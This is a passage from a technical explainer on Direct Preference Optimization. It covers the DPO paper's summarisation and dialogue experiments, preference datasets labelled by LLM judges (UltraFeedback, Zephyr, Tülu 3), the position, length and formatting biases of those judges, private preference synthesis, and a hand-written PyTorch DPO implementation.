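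All three systems won less often when GPT-4 was the judge than when people were. The gap was largest for the SFT model, which won 43% of comparisons judged by the volunteers and 32% of those judged by GPT-4 with the concise prompt. GPT-4 ranked the systems in the same order as people did, but its percentages are a poor guide to how people would vote.

The agreement rates also need to be compared with chance. PPO at temperature 1 lost so often that GPT-4 and a volunteer would agree about 75% of the time even if each chose at random with their own win rates. They actually agreed 85% of the time. In the comparison of DPO with PPO, where the summaries were closer in quality, chance alone gives 51% agreement, and GPT-4 with the concise prompt reached 67%. Two volunteers agreed only 65% of the time on that comparison, so GPT-4 was about as good a substitute for one volunteer as another volunteer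 was.

The experiments used a fixed version of GPT-4 from March 2023 as the judge. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists that version's shutdown date as 26 March 2026, so nobody can now repeat the evaluation with the same judge through OpenAI's service.

### Dialogue

The third task used HH-RLHF, the Anthropic dataset that contains the malaria pair. It has about 170,000 dialogues, each ending in a preference pair whose responses came from a language model. For the helpfulness part, crowdworkers asked models for advice or for help with a task and picked the more helpful reply.

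Rafailov and colleagues started from Pythia-2.8B, an open model that had only been pretrained. No standard SFT model existed for this dataset, so they first trained Pythia on the chosen responses, then ran DPO on the result. They tested the DPO model on dialogues with a single question. They used GPT-4 to judge whether the model's answer was more helpful than the response that people had preferred in the dataset.

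The main baseline was best-of-128 sampling. The SFT model generates 128 answers to each question, a reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. This avoids reinforcement learning, but each answer the user sees takes 128 times as much computation to generate. Sampling more than 128 answers brought no further gain. DPO matched or beat this baseline with one sample per question, and it was the only computationally efficient method to improve on the dataset's chosen responses.

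The dialogue test had no working PPO baseline. The researchers tried a public model that others had trained on this dataset with PPO, but couldn't find a prompt or temperature that made it beat the original Pythia. They used best-of-128 as a rough stand-in for PPO, partly because of their results on summaries. The test is therefore good evidence that DPO works, but only weak evidence that it beats reinforcement learning. The volunteers also judged only summaries, so nobody compared GPT-4's judgments of helpfulness with people's.

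The training is easy to repeat. In 2025, Shashidhar, Ritik and colleagues ran the original code with the same model and dataset for *Inducing Robustness in a 2-dimensional Direct Preference Optimisation Paradigm*. SFT took 220 minutes and DPO took 280. They describe their findings as in line with the original ones, but their "win rate" measured how often the model could tell the preferred response from the rejected one, which is an easier test than writing a better answer.

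### Training without the gradient weight

The poor performance of one baseline, unlikelihood training, is informative because the method is DPO without the gradient weight. The only other difference is an optional coefficient that reduces how strongly training lowers the rejected response's probability. Removing the weight also removes the reference model, which affects DPO's gradient only through the weight.

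Unlikelihood training was usable on film reviews, but on Reddit posts it produced strings of repeated words instead of summaries. Rafailov and colleagues blamed its unlimited pressure to make rejected responses less likely, and left it out of the summary and dialogue comparisons.

The arithmetic for a single token shows why that pressure comes to dominate. A model turns a raw score for each token into a probability p, and the gradient of log p with respect to the token's own score is 1 − p. A chosen token at a probability of 0.99 is therefore pushed up by only 0.01, while a rejected token at 0.01 is pushed down by 0.99, and the downward push stays near 1 however improbable the token becomes. Because all tokens share the model's parameters, continuing to push down responses that the model would never write can damage the text that it does write.

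Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, isolated this effect while studying unlearning, which means making a model forget particular training examples. The usual method lowers the probability of those examples directly. When they tried it on Llama 2 7B with invented author biographies, the model's general performance collapsed and it, too, wrote gibberish. They replaced the loss with a version of DPO that has only rejected responses. Its gradient is the same as before, multiplied by the weight

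```
w = 2 · σ( β log( π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) )
```

At the start of training, w is 1. With β = 0.1, w drops to 0.24 when the response's log-probability has fallen by 20, and to 0.04 when it has fallen by 40. Training was much more stable with this weight. Zhang and colleagues proved that, for a simple logistic model, the weight makes the parameters' distance from their starting point grow in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, rather than to the number itself.

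This supports Rafailov and colleagues' explanation of the failure. The weight slows the damage but does not control which responses gain probability. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports that under ordinary DPO, the chosen and rejected responses could both become less likely, even as the model got better at separating them.

### Size, raters and the PPO baselines

The largest model in these experiments had 6 billion parameters, far fewer than the 175 billion of the largest InstructGPT model. A commenter on *direct preference optimization in one minute*, a post on the forum LessWrong, noted that nobody seemed to have tested whether DPO scaled better than RLHF. Before the end of 2023, *RLHF progress*, an issue of Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, reported that DPO had been scaled to 70 billion parameters. This showed that DPO could run at that size, but not that it would outperform PPO there.

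Researchers have kept using the small tasks as tests anyway. *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* (2025) still used GPT-2-large on film reviews and Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's dialogues. Summarisation also remains popular because summaries are short and their faults are usually easy to spot, as *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) explains. Good results on summaries may be weak evidence of how well a method works for long answers to open questions.

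The human evidence is limited, with fewer than 600 judgements from two dozen people of similar background. Only 272 compared DPO directly with PPO at its best temperature.

The greatest doubt is whether PPO was tuned well enough. The researchers tuned it on film reviews, and they say they did little to tune β for DPO on summaries, so the comparison did not obviously favour their own method. But PPO has many more settings to get wrong. For its original work on Reddit summaries, OpenAI had searched for good settings separately for SFT, the reward model and PPO. In the DPO experiments, PPO lost to DPO even when it had the true reward, and its summaries got much worse at a higher temperature. Poor tuning may explain both results, and later comparisons with stronger PPO baselines were less favourable to DPO.

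## Preference data labelled by language models

DPO appeared in May 2023, but no popular model used it until Hugging Face's Zephyr in October. Lambert attributes the delay to researchers having to find suitable preference pairs and discover that DPO works best with surprisingly low learning rates. Zephyr's preference pairs came from UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled entirely by GPT-4.

Before UltraFeedback, open groups had little preference data to train on. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) counts the pairs in the main public datasets. OpenAI's had 92,858, but they covered only summaries. Anthropic's helpfulness data had 118,263, and OpenAssistant, a volunteer project, had 17,966. UltraFeedback has 340,025 pairs on a wide range of requests.

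### Four ways to make a pair

The reason for calling one response better than the other can come from four places:

| What decides which response is better | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| People | Labellers compare responses sampled from models | Slow and expensive, and labellers often disagree |
| An LLM judge | A language model scores or compares the responses | The judge may reward length, layout or position |
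| The request to the writer | A model writes a better or worse version to order | The two versions may differ in only one narrow way |
| A program | The program checks several answers and pairs a right one with a wrong one | Only works where a program can recognise a right answer |

Anthropic's Constitutional AI, from December 2022, used a language model both to rewrite responses and to label preferences. The researchers asked a model to criticise its own reply to a harmful request using a written principle, then to rewrite the reply, and they fine-tuned on the rewrites. For the preference labels, they asked a model a multiple-choice question about which of two responses better fitted a principle, and used the probabilities it gave the two options as the label. People still supplied the labels for helpfulness. Cui and colleagues wanted AI labels for everything, and thought earlier efforts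 like this one were too narrow to improve a general chat model.

### UltraFeedback

Cui and colleagues took 63,967 prompts from six public datasets, which included questions with false premises and ChatGPT conversations that users had shared. For each prompt, they randomly chose four of 17 models, ranging from Alpaca 7B to GPT-4, to write answers. They also instructed each model to favour a quality such as honesty, which made the answers more varied.

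The pool includes several sizes of the same model family, such as Llama 2 Chat with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, so that the same writing style appears in both good and bad responses. This makes a model trained on the data less likely to learn to favour a style instead of quality.

GPT-4 then scored each response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Honesty here means expressing the right amount of confidence. The scoring prompt contained all four responses and a description of what each score meant, and GPT-4 had to give a reason for every score.

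Cui and colleagues also had GPT-4 give each response a single overall mark, without showing it the other three. They trained one reward model on the separate scores and another on the overall marks, and mixed the same human data into both training sets. On WebGPT, a set of human comparisons that neither model was trained on, the model trained on separate scores was 65.2% accurate and the one trained on overall marks was 62.0% accurate. The difference may be because the separate scores are more precise, or because GPT-4 marks more consistently when given all four responses together.

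The example below turns one prompt into a preference pair, using invented responses and scores. The prompt is "What causes malaria, and can I catch it by sitting next to someone who has it?"

| Response | Instructions | Truthfulness | Honesty | Helpfulness | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "A parasite that mosquitoes carry. No, you can't catch it that way." | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4.75 |
| B: "A parasite that mosquitoes carry." | 3 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 4.00 |
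| C: "I don't know what malaria is." | 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 2.75 |
| D: "A bacterium. Yes, it spreads through coughing." | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.00 |

Response A has the highest mean, so it becomes the chosen response. In the version of the data most people use for DPO, the rejected response is a random pick from the other three. The pair rewards answering the whole question if that pick is B, and getting the facts right if it is D.

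A's average score is 0.75 higher than B's and 2.75 higher than D's, but the DPO loss doesn't use the size of the gap. Choosing which qualities to average is also a value judgement. C outranks D because two of the four qualities penalise false statements, so a dataset with different criteria could prefer an attempted answer to an admission of ignorance.

### Zephyr

The random pick comes from Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023), in *Zephyr*. They could have used the lowest-scoring response, but they wanted more variety and harder comparisons. Their recipe had three steps and no human labels:

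1. Fine-tune Mistral 7B, an open pretrained model, on about 200,000 dialogues written by GPT-3.5.
2. Turn UltraFeedback's scores into one pair per prompt.
3. Run DPO on those pairs, with the fine-tuned model as the reference.

The dialogues needed cleaning first. The full set had 1.47 million dialogues, and a model trained on all of them made capitalisation errors and began answers with phrases such as "I don't have personal experiences", even when asked how to clean a car. A model trained on synthetic data picks up the habits of the model that generated it, and filtering removes only the habits that somebody notices.

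For DPO, Tunstall and colleagues set β to 0.1 and used a peak learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, one-fortieth of their rate for SFT. Training usually took two to four hours on 16 GPUs. Zephyr scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades two-turn conversations out of ten. Llama 2 Chat, which has ten times as many parameters and was trained with a large amount of human feedback, scored 6.86. Zephyr was still much weaker than the leading commercial models at maths and coding.

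A smaller experiment separates the steps. Each stage in it ran for one pass through the data, and AlpacaEval is the percentage of answers that GPT-4 preferred to those of an older OpenAI model:

| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| DPO without SFT | 4.76 | 30.8% |
| SFT | 6.64 | 85.7% |
| SFT, then more SFT on UltraFeedback's best responses | 6.19 | 78.5% |
| SFT, then DPO | 7.00 | 86.1% |

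DPO could not replace SFT, because a model trained with DPO without SFT first struggled even with the format of a conversation. Extra training to imitate the best responses lowered scores on both MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, so the benefit of DPO must have come from contrasting them with worse ones, as in the Reddit experiments. DPO's gain was large on MT-Bench, but its AlpacaEval gain of 0.4 points is smaller than the standard error of about 1.2, although Tunstall and colleagues describe both gains as large. The final Zephyr, which had three passes of DPO, reached 90.6% on AlpacaEval.

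GPT-4 labelled the training data and also graded both benchmarks. Tunstall and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 gives higher scores to models trained on its own output, so some of Zephyr's improvement may come from producing the kind of answers GPT-4 scores highly.

### Tülu 3

The Allen Institute for AI published a larger version of the UltraFeedback procedure in *Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for turning Llama 3.1 into an assistant. The team replaced the older models in the pool and added some responses from the model they were about to train. GPT-4o scored the responses on the same four qualities, and the team turned the scores into pairs as for Zephyr.

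The final mix for the 8-billion-parameter model had 271,409 pairs:

| Source of the prompts | Pairs |
|---|---|
| SFT prompts, with responses from other models | 96,911 |
| SFT prompts, with one response from the Tülu model itself | 19,444 |
| Prompts with added constraints, such as a word limit | 65,530 |
| UltraFeedback, without its TruthfulQA questions | 41,635 |
| WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots | 17,207 |
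| WildChat prompts that already contained constraints | 10,792 |
| Constrained prompts with a deliberately flawed response | 19,890 |

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) estimated that GPT-4o's labels cost about $10,000, or under four cents a pair. They proposed removing the judge and assuming that a larger model's response is better than a smaller one's.

The choice of judge made little difference. The Tülu team had five models label the same 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts and trained a model on each set of labels. The average benchmark score was 57.3 with GPT-4o, 57.2 with Llama 3.1 405B and 56.6 with Llama 3.1 70B, the lowest of the five. For comparison, SFT runs that differed only in random seed varied by 0.3 points. An open model can therefore do the labelling with little loss of quality, at least for general chat data.

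Adding new prompts helped more than adding extra pairs from the same prompts. UltraFeedback has four responses per prompt, which can form up to six pairs. One experiment compared 64,000 pairs, one for each prompt, with 383,000 pairs built from the same prompts. The two sets gave similar average results, and the larger one did slightly worse on some tests. Prompts the model had not seen during SFT worked slightly better than reused ones, although the best mix contained both.

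The final mix beat UltraFeedback overall by 1.8 points for the 8-billion-parameter model and 3.3 points for the 70-billion one. The team suspects that most of UltraFeedback's responses came from models too weak to teach a 70-billion-parameter model much.

### Adding the model's own responses

UltraFeedback is off-policy for a new model because older models wrote all of its responses. Training on it with DPO changes the probability of text that the new model might never produce. The Tülu team tested whether on-policy responses would help by building three datasets from the same SFT prompts. In the first, other models wrote both responses in every pair. In the second, the Tülu SFT model always wrote one of the two. The third combined pairs of both types so that each model contributed equally.

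Including the model's own responses improved the average score over using other models alone. This is a fairly weak form of on-policy data, because another model still wrote one response in each pair and the model's own responses were generated before DPO began. Lambert attributes the benefit to the loss acting on the kind of text the model generates. Later work on delta learning, including the data for the Olmo 3 models, emphasised the gap between the two responses more than which model wrote them.

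### Writing a worse response to order

The 19,890 pairs with a deliberately flawed response needed no judge. The team started with prompts that contained constraints, each paired with a good response. They asked GPT-4o to relax one constraint in each prompt, so that a response to the new prompt would break the original constraint. If the original prompt asked for a poem of exactly four lines without the letter "e", the altered prompt might drop the rule about the letter. The response to the altered prompt became the rejected response to the original prompt.

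The main difference between the two responses in each pair is that one breaks a constraint. Training on these pairs clearly improved results on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, and barely changed the average score. Similar sets of pairs for maths and code slightly lowered the average and didn't improve the skills they were meant to teach.

A writer can also produce both versions. Llama 3.1 70B did so for the small politeness dataset used in the training run below.

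The team also tried using a program to filter a judge's choices. They generated more than 66,000 pairs with added constraints, had GPT-4o choose the better response in each, and kept only the pairs whose chosen response satisfied its constraints. About 26,000 pairs remained, so GPT-4o's preferred response often broke a rule that a short program could test. But the checked pairs raised the IFEval score by only one point, and the team used the unchecked version in the final mix.

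### Pairs from checked answers

Maths problems with known answers don't need a judge at all. In *How to align open LLMs in 2025* (Schmid, 2025), a tutorial for a single consumer graphics card, the starting point is a Llama 3.1 8B model already fine-tuned on maths. The steps are:

1. Take 5,000 school-level word problems.
2. Sample four solutions to each from the model itself.
3. Use a short pattern-matching script to check whether each solution contains the right answer.
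4. Pair a right solution with a wrong one, and skip the problem if all four are right or all four are wrong.

This left about 1,900 pairs. If the model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that four attempts include both a success and a failure is

```
1 − p⁴ − (1 − p)⁴
```

That is 88% when p is 0.5, 34% when p is 0.9 and 4% when p is 0.99. The procedure therefore concentrates on problems the model sometimes solves, without anyone having to rate their difficulty. The model learns nothing from problems it can't yet solve.

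After three passes of DPO, the model correctly answered 59% of the problems in GSM8K, a standard maths test, five points more than before. Training took about an hour on one H100 GPU. Schmid calls the checking script naive because it only searches for the answer. A solution can reach the right number through faulty reasoning, or mention it by accident, and DPO would then reward the mistake.

### Order

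When no program can check the answer, the quality of the pairs depends on the judge. One common fault is that the judge's verdict depends on which response comes first. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 models as judges and measured, for 16 of them, how often the verdict changed when the two responses were swapped. The median rate was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, a harder set where one answer is objectively correct.

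The judges varied widely around this average. Across both orders, Gemini 2.5 Pro split its choices almost evenly between the two positions, but Qwen 3 8B chose one position about 69% of the time. Qwen was also the most repeatable judge in the study, so asking it the same question again would have made its labels look very reliable, even though it was repeating the same error.

Position bias seems to be worse with long responses. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reports that when the two responses swapped places, GPT-5.2 gave contradictory verdicts on 55.6% of pairs in one dataset, and GPT-4o-mini did so on 78.7% in another.

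The usual remedy is to have the model compare each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and drop the pair if the answers conflict. This doubles the number of comparisons, but the dropped pairs are mostly ones that would add little to training. In *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026), models compared school texts that teachers had already ranked by how easy they were to understand. GPT-5.4-mini gave the same verdict in both orders on 66% of the closest pairs and 96% of the most distant ones. With student essays, the figures were 62% and 84%.

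The Bradley-Terry model explains why errors on close pairs do less harm. If two responses differ in score by Δ, the log-probabilities of the right and wrong labels also differ by Δ:

```
log σ(Δ) − log σ(−Δ) = Δ
```

The two labels are almost equally probable when Δ is 0.1, but when Δ is 3, a wrong label is about 20 times less probable than the right one, and training on it pushes the model strongly in the wrong direction. Judging each pair in both orders catches few of these mistakes if the judge consistently favours the wrong response.

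### Length

Measurements of length bias conflict. Norman and colleagues found almost no relationship between a judge's verdict and the difference in length between the answers, with a correlation below 0.011 for all 21 models. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, padded answers to about 2.8 times their length without improving them, and found a strong relationship in some models. The score below is the share of pairs where the judge preferred the longer answer minus the share where it preferred the shorter one, so an unbiased judge would score zero.

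| Judge | Preference for the padded answer | Preference for markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Norman and colleagues used ordinary answers, in which length varies along with content, so other differences can hide a judge's length bias. Soumik's test isolates length, so it is the better guide to what a judge does when two answers are equally good. All five judges usually preferred a complete answer to one cut short, so they were not simply reacting to length.

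People also prefer longer answers. In a comparison of speech models, *MTalk-Bench* (2025) reports a length bias of 17.3% for model judges and 12.9% for people. Only the difference is specific to model judges, but a policy trained on their labels can learn to exploit the whole bias.

One remedy is to tell the judge what to value, as the concise prompt did for GPT-4 in the Reddit experiments. Soumik combined this with the remedy for order bias. The judge scored five criteria and reasoned step by step, then repeated this with the responses swapped. If the two verdicts conflicted, the result counted as a tie. Agreement with human labels rose by 11.5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The gains for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o were not statistically significant.

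### Layout and a judge's own style

The last column of the table shows the largest bias in Soumik's tests. Each pair had the same content, once as plain prose and once with markdown headings and lists. On a sample of 30 pairs, two people preferred markdown 57% of the time, while every judge except GPT-4o preferred it between 73% and 97% of the time. One remedy is to strip the formatting from both responses before judging, although the judge then can't reward a table that makes an answer clearer.

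A model used as a judge may also favour its own writing. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 was both the judge and one of the 17 models that wrote responses, so it probably scored its own response on about 24% of the prompts. Lambert says such a judge is slightly more likely to choose text from the same company's models or from others with a similar style.

A judge's bias towards its own responses is hard to measure, because a strong model's responses may actually be better. Even a preference for its own wrong answers is weak evidence of bias, because a model that cannot solve a problem will often miss the error in any wrong solution, whoever wrote it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore counts only a judge's extra preference for its own bad answer over a similarly bad one from another model.

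The simplest precaution is to use a judge from a different family than the models that wrote the responses. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) explores changing both the style of the responses and the judge's training data.

### How AI labels compare with human ones

Cui and colleagues asked three students to judge 400 pairs, with ties allowed, so random guessing would produce 33% agreement. GPT-4 agreed with an individual student 59.7% of the time on average, while the students agreed with one another 54.7% to 58.1% of the time. By this measure, GPT-4 was as good a labeller as another student. On reasoning problems it did worse than the students, whose verdicts were closer to those of an expert who had worked out the right answers.

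Training reward models on UltraFeedback is a more practical test of its labels, because it shows what a model can learn from them. A reward model trained only on UltraFeedback predicted human choices correctly 66.8% of the time across four datasets. Adding human comparisons to the training data raised this to 71.0%, but nearly all of the improvement was on the three datasets that supplied those comparisons. On the fourth, WebGPT, accuracy went from 65.1% to 65.2%. The model mainly learned the habits of particular groups of labellers from the added comparisons.

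Newer judges don't agree with people perfectly either. On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues' 21 judges matched the human label between 79% and 85% of the time when they left out human ties. They recommend Cohen's κ instead, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

```
κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)
```

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched 84.9% of labels but had a κ of only 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement of about one-third. Chance explains only part of it, because 84.9% agreement with a chance rate of one-third gives a κ of 0.77. Most of the rest probably comes from ties, which their percentage leaves out and κ appears to include. If so, the judges are better at picking a clear winner than at recognising ties, which matters less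 for DPO because a tie produces no pair.

The ranking of the judges changed a lot with the task. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth of the 21 on MT-Bench, which records people's preferences, but second from last on JudgeBench, which tests correctness. A judge that works well for chat may therefore be a poor choice for labelling maths or code.

The clearest advantage of AI labels is their low cost. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), labelling a short TikTok comment as hateful or not cost 8.3 cents with a human and about 0.1 cents with GPT-5.2. Comparing two long answers costs more with either kind of labeller, judging by the four cents per pair for Tülu 3.

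### Generating preference data from private conversations

Some of the most useful preference data is hard to share because it contains what real people asked and which answers they liked. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (Gao and Yang, 2026) proposes publishing synthetic pairs that reflect the users' preferences but limit what anyone can learn about any single example in the original data.

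Differential privacy makes that limit precise. Take two datasets D and D′ that differ in one entry, and run the same randomised procedure A on both. For any set S of possible outputs, the procedure must satisfy

```
P[A(D) in S] ≤ e^ε · P[A(D′) in S] + δ
```

A smaller ε gives stronger privacy. With ε = 2, including someone's entry can make an outcome at most about 7.4 times as likely, apart from the small allowance δ. Procedures meet this condition by adding random noise to what they compute from the private data.

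Gao and Yang's method, DPPrefSyn, converts each private prompt and response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It subtracts the numbers for the rejected response from those for the chosen one. The result represents what the user preferred, such as more detail or a politer tone. It then compresses these differences and groups similar ones, adding noise at both stages.

Each group then gets a simple reward model, a list of weights θ trained with noisy gradients. Its loss for a compressed difference z is −log σ(θ · z). Separate models can account for groups of users who want different things, which a single Bradley-Terry score cannot do.

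The remaining steps don't use the private conversations. A language model writes several responses to each of a set of public prompts. The method picks one of the groups at random, with larger groups more likely, and scores the responses with that group's reward model. The highest-scoring response becomes the chosen one and the lowest the rejected one, unless their scores are too close. Because the noise is already in the reward models, anyone can reuse the finished pairs, with DPO or another method, without weakening the privacy guarantee.

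With ε = 2, Gao and Yang trained Pythia-2.8B with DPO on synthetic pairs based on Anthropic's dialogues. The resulting model had a win rate of 56.5% with GPT-4o as the judge, compared with 37.0% when trained on the real data. The synthetic pairs also contain newly written responses, which may be better than those in Anthropic's 2022 dataset, and the method discards close comparisons, so the result doesn't show that noisy preferences are better than real ones. It does suggest that a developer can learn from private preferences without training on the conversations themselves.

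## Writing DPO from scratch

Once the preference pairs exist, Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* can run DPO in a few lines of code with its default settings. Writing it by hand takes about 60 lines of PyTorch, a library for training neural networks. Doing so is useful because most mistakes in DPO do not crash the program. Training continues with slightly wrong numbers, and the loss may still fall.

The code below trains Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, an open chat model with half a billion parameters. It assumes that `pairs` is a list of dictionaries, each with a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response.

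```python
import copy
import torch
import torch.nn.functional as F
from torch.utils.data import DataLoader
from transformers import AutoModelForCausalLM, AutoTokenizer

name, dev = "Qwen/Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct", "cuda"
tok = AutoTokenizer.from_pretrained(name)
policy = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained(name, dtype=torch.float32).to(dev)
ref = copy.deepcopy(policy).requires_grad_(False)
policy.eval()
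ref.eval()
```

`deepcopy` makes the reference a separate model, and `requires_grad_(False)` freezes it. `eval()` switches off dropout, which randomly zeroes some of a network's internal values during training, but the policy can still learn in this mode.

The starting model should already be able to answer in roughly the style of the data. *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, a guide from the AI company Thinking Machines, warns that training on responses very unfamiliar to the model still runs but makes it behave strangely.

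The setting `dtype=torch.float32` matters because many models come in bfloat16, a 16-bit format too coarse for DPO's small updates. Bfloat16 has only two or three significant digits, and near 0.02, a typical size for a weight, neighbouring numbers are about 0.0001 apart. At DPO's low learning rate, one update changes a weight by about 0.000001, so most updates would be lost to rounding. Hugging Face's trainer loads models in float32 by default, but since version 5 the underlying Transformers library has used the format specified in the model's configuration. To save time, a program can keep the weights in float32 and do only the matrix multiplications in bfloat16.

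### Formatting and tokenising

A chat model takes its prompt in a fixed layout, with markers that show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. The tokeniser can add these markers.

```python
def encode(prompt, response):
    text = tok.apply_chat_template([{"role": "user", "content": prompt}],
                                   add_generation_prompt=True, tokenize=False)
    p = tok(text, add_special_tokens=False)["input_ids"]
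    r = tok(response, add_special_tokens=False)["input_ids"] + [tok.eos_token_id]
    return p + r, [0] * len(p) + [1] * len(r)
```

The function returns the token IDs and a mask of the same length, with 0 for each prompt token and 1 for each response token. DPO uses the probability of the response given the prompt, so the mask leaves out the probabilities of the prompt tokens. The response must end with the stop token that the model's chat format uses to end a turn.

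Tokenising the prompt and response separately ensures that both responses in a pair follow the same prompt tokens. It also matches generation, where the model receives a finished prompt and adds tokens after it. `add_special_tokens=False` prevents the tokeniser from adding a second start-of-text marker to a prompt that already has one.

Some sequences will be too long for the available memory. The simplest solution is to drop those pairs:

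```python
def fits(p, limit=1024):
    return all(len(encode(p["prompt"], p[k])[0]) <= limit
               for k in ("chosen", "rejected"))

pairs = [p for p in pairs if fits(p)]
```

Hugging Face's trainer cuts off everything after 1,024 tokens by default. A shortened response loses its stop token and often its conclusion, and a very long prompt can leave no room for a response at all. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) excludes pairs with an empty response or a sequence of more than 4,096 tokens. Dropping long pairs has a drawback too, because it removes the longest answers from the data.

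### Padding

A graphics card processes several sequences at once as a rectangular block, so shorter ones need filler tokens at the end.

```python
def make_batch(pairs):
    rows = [encode(p["prompt"], p["chosen"]) for p in pairs]
    rows += [encode(p["prompt"], p["rejected"]) for p in pairs]
    width = max(len(ids) for ids, _ in rows)
    ids = torch.full((len(rows), width), tok.pad_token_id)
    attn, mask = torch.zeros_like(ids), torch.zeros_like(ids)
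    for i, (x, m) in enumerate(rows):
        ids[i, :len(x)] = torch.tensor(x)
        attn[i, :len(x)] = 1
        mask[i, :len(x)] = torch.tensor(m)
    return ids.to(dev), attn.to(dev), mask.to(dev)
```

Four pairs become eight rows, with the four chosen responses first. `attn` marks the real tokens, prompt and response, and `mask` marks only the response. Because the padding comes last and the model reads from left to right, it cannot affect the predictions for real tokens.

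### From logits to one number per response

At each position, the model outputs a logit, or raw score, for every token that could come next. The scores at one position therefore belong with the token at the following position. For the prompt "What is malaria?" and the response "A parasitic disease", leaving out the chat markers, they line up like this:

| Position | Token the model has just read | Token to score | Counts? |
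|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What | is | no |
| 2 | is | malaria | no |
| 3 | malaria | ? | no |
| 4 | ? | A | yes |
| 5 | A | parasitic | yes |
| 6 | parasitic | disease | yes |
| 7 | disease | (stop) | yes |
| 8 | (stop) | nothing | no |

The model predicts the first token of the response at the last position of the prompt. To match each prediction with the token it predicts, the code drops the last set of logits and the first token of the sequence. It must shift the mask along with the tokens.

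```python
def response_logps(model, ids, attn, mask, average=False):
    logits = model(input_ids=ids, attention_mask=attn).logits[:, :-1].float()
    labels, mask = ids[:, 1:], mask[:, 1:]
    logps = logits.log_softmax(-1).gather(2, labels.unsqueeze(2)).squeeze(2)
    total = (logps * mask).sum(1)
    return total / mask.sum(1) if average else total
```

`log_softmax` turns the logits into log-probabilities for the whole vocabulary, and `gather` picks out the one for the token that came next. Multiplying by the mask removes the prompt and padding, and the sum gives one log-probability per response. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.algorithms.loss_functions* computes token log-probabilities with the same shift.

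NVIDIA's code also converts the logits to float32 first, as `.float()` does here. Between 128 and 256, bfloat16 can represent only whole numbers, so a response log-probability of −208.4 would become −208. With β = 0.1, this rounding can shift an implicit reward by up to 0.05, which is as large as many real differences early in training.

### The loss on one pair

```python
def dpo_loss(pol, old, beta=0.1):
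    (pc, pr), (rc, rr) = pol.chunk(2), old.chunk(2)
    margin = beta * ((pc - pr) - (rc - rr))
    return -F.logsigmoid(margin), margin
```

`pol` holds the policy's log-probabilities, `old` holds the reference model's, and `chunk` separates the chosen half from the rejected half. `logsigmoid` is safer than taking the logarithm of a sigmoid, because the sigmoid of a very negative number rounds to zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

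Suppose the sums for one pair are:

| | Chosen | Rejected | Chosen minus rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | −12 | −15 | 3 |
| Reference model | −13 | −14 | 1 |
| Policy minus reference | 1 | −1 | 2 |

Multiplying the 2 in the corner by β = 0.1 gives a reward margin of 0.2. The loss is −log σ(0.2) ≈ 0.598, and the gradient weight is σ(−0.2) ≈ 0.450.

The derivative of the loss with respect to the chosen log-probability is −0.1 × 0.450 = −0.045, and with respect to the rejected one it is +0.045. As a check, raising the chosen log-probability from −12 to −11 increases the margin to 0.3 and lowers the loss by 0.044, to 0.554.

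### The training loop

```python
def losses_for(batch, beta=0.1):
    pol = response_logps(policy, *batch)
    with torch.no_grad():
        old = response_logps(ref, *batch)
    return dpo_loss(pol, old, beta)

opt = torch.optim.RMSprop(policy.parameters(), lr=1e-6)
sched = torch.optim.lr_scheduler.LambdaLR(opt, lambda s: min(1.0, (s + 1) / 150))
loader = DataLoader(pairs, batch_size=4, shuffle=True, drop_last=True,
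                    collate_fn=make_batch)

for i, batch in enumerate(loader, start=1):
    losses, margins = losses_for(batch)
    (losses.mean() / 16).backward()
    if i % 16 == 0:
        opt.step()
        sched.step()
        opt.zero_grad()
```

Both models process both responses, but `no_grad` stops PyTorch from tracking gradients through the reference model, and the optimiser receives only the policy's parameters. The loop adds up gradients from 16 groups of four pairs before each update, which matches the DPO paper's batch size of 64 pairs without holding 128 sequences in memory at once.

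A useful log contains the loss, the average margin, the share of pairs with a positive margin, and the average implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses. The two rewards need separate entries because the margin can grow while both responses become less likely.

### Sum or average

The `average` switch in `response_logps` changes the method. The derivation of DPO requires the sum over tokens, and dividing that sum by the number of tokens gives length-normalised DPO. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, use this version, whose loss is

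```
L = − log σ( (β/|y_w|) · log( π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) )
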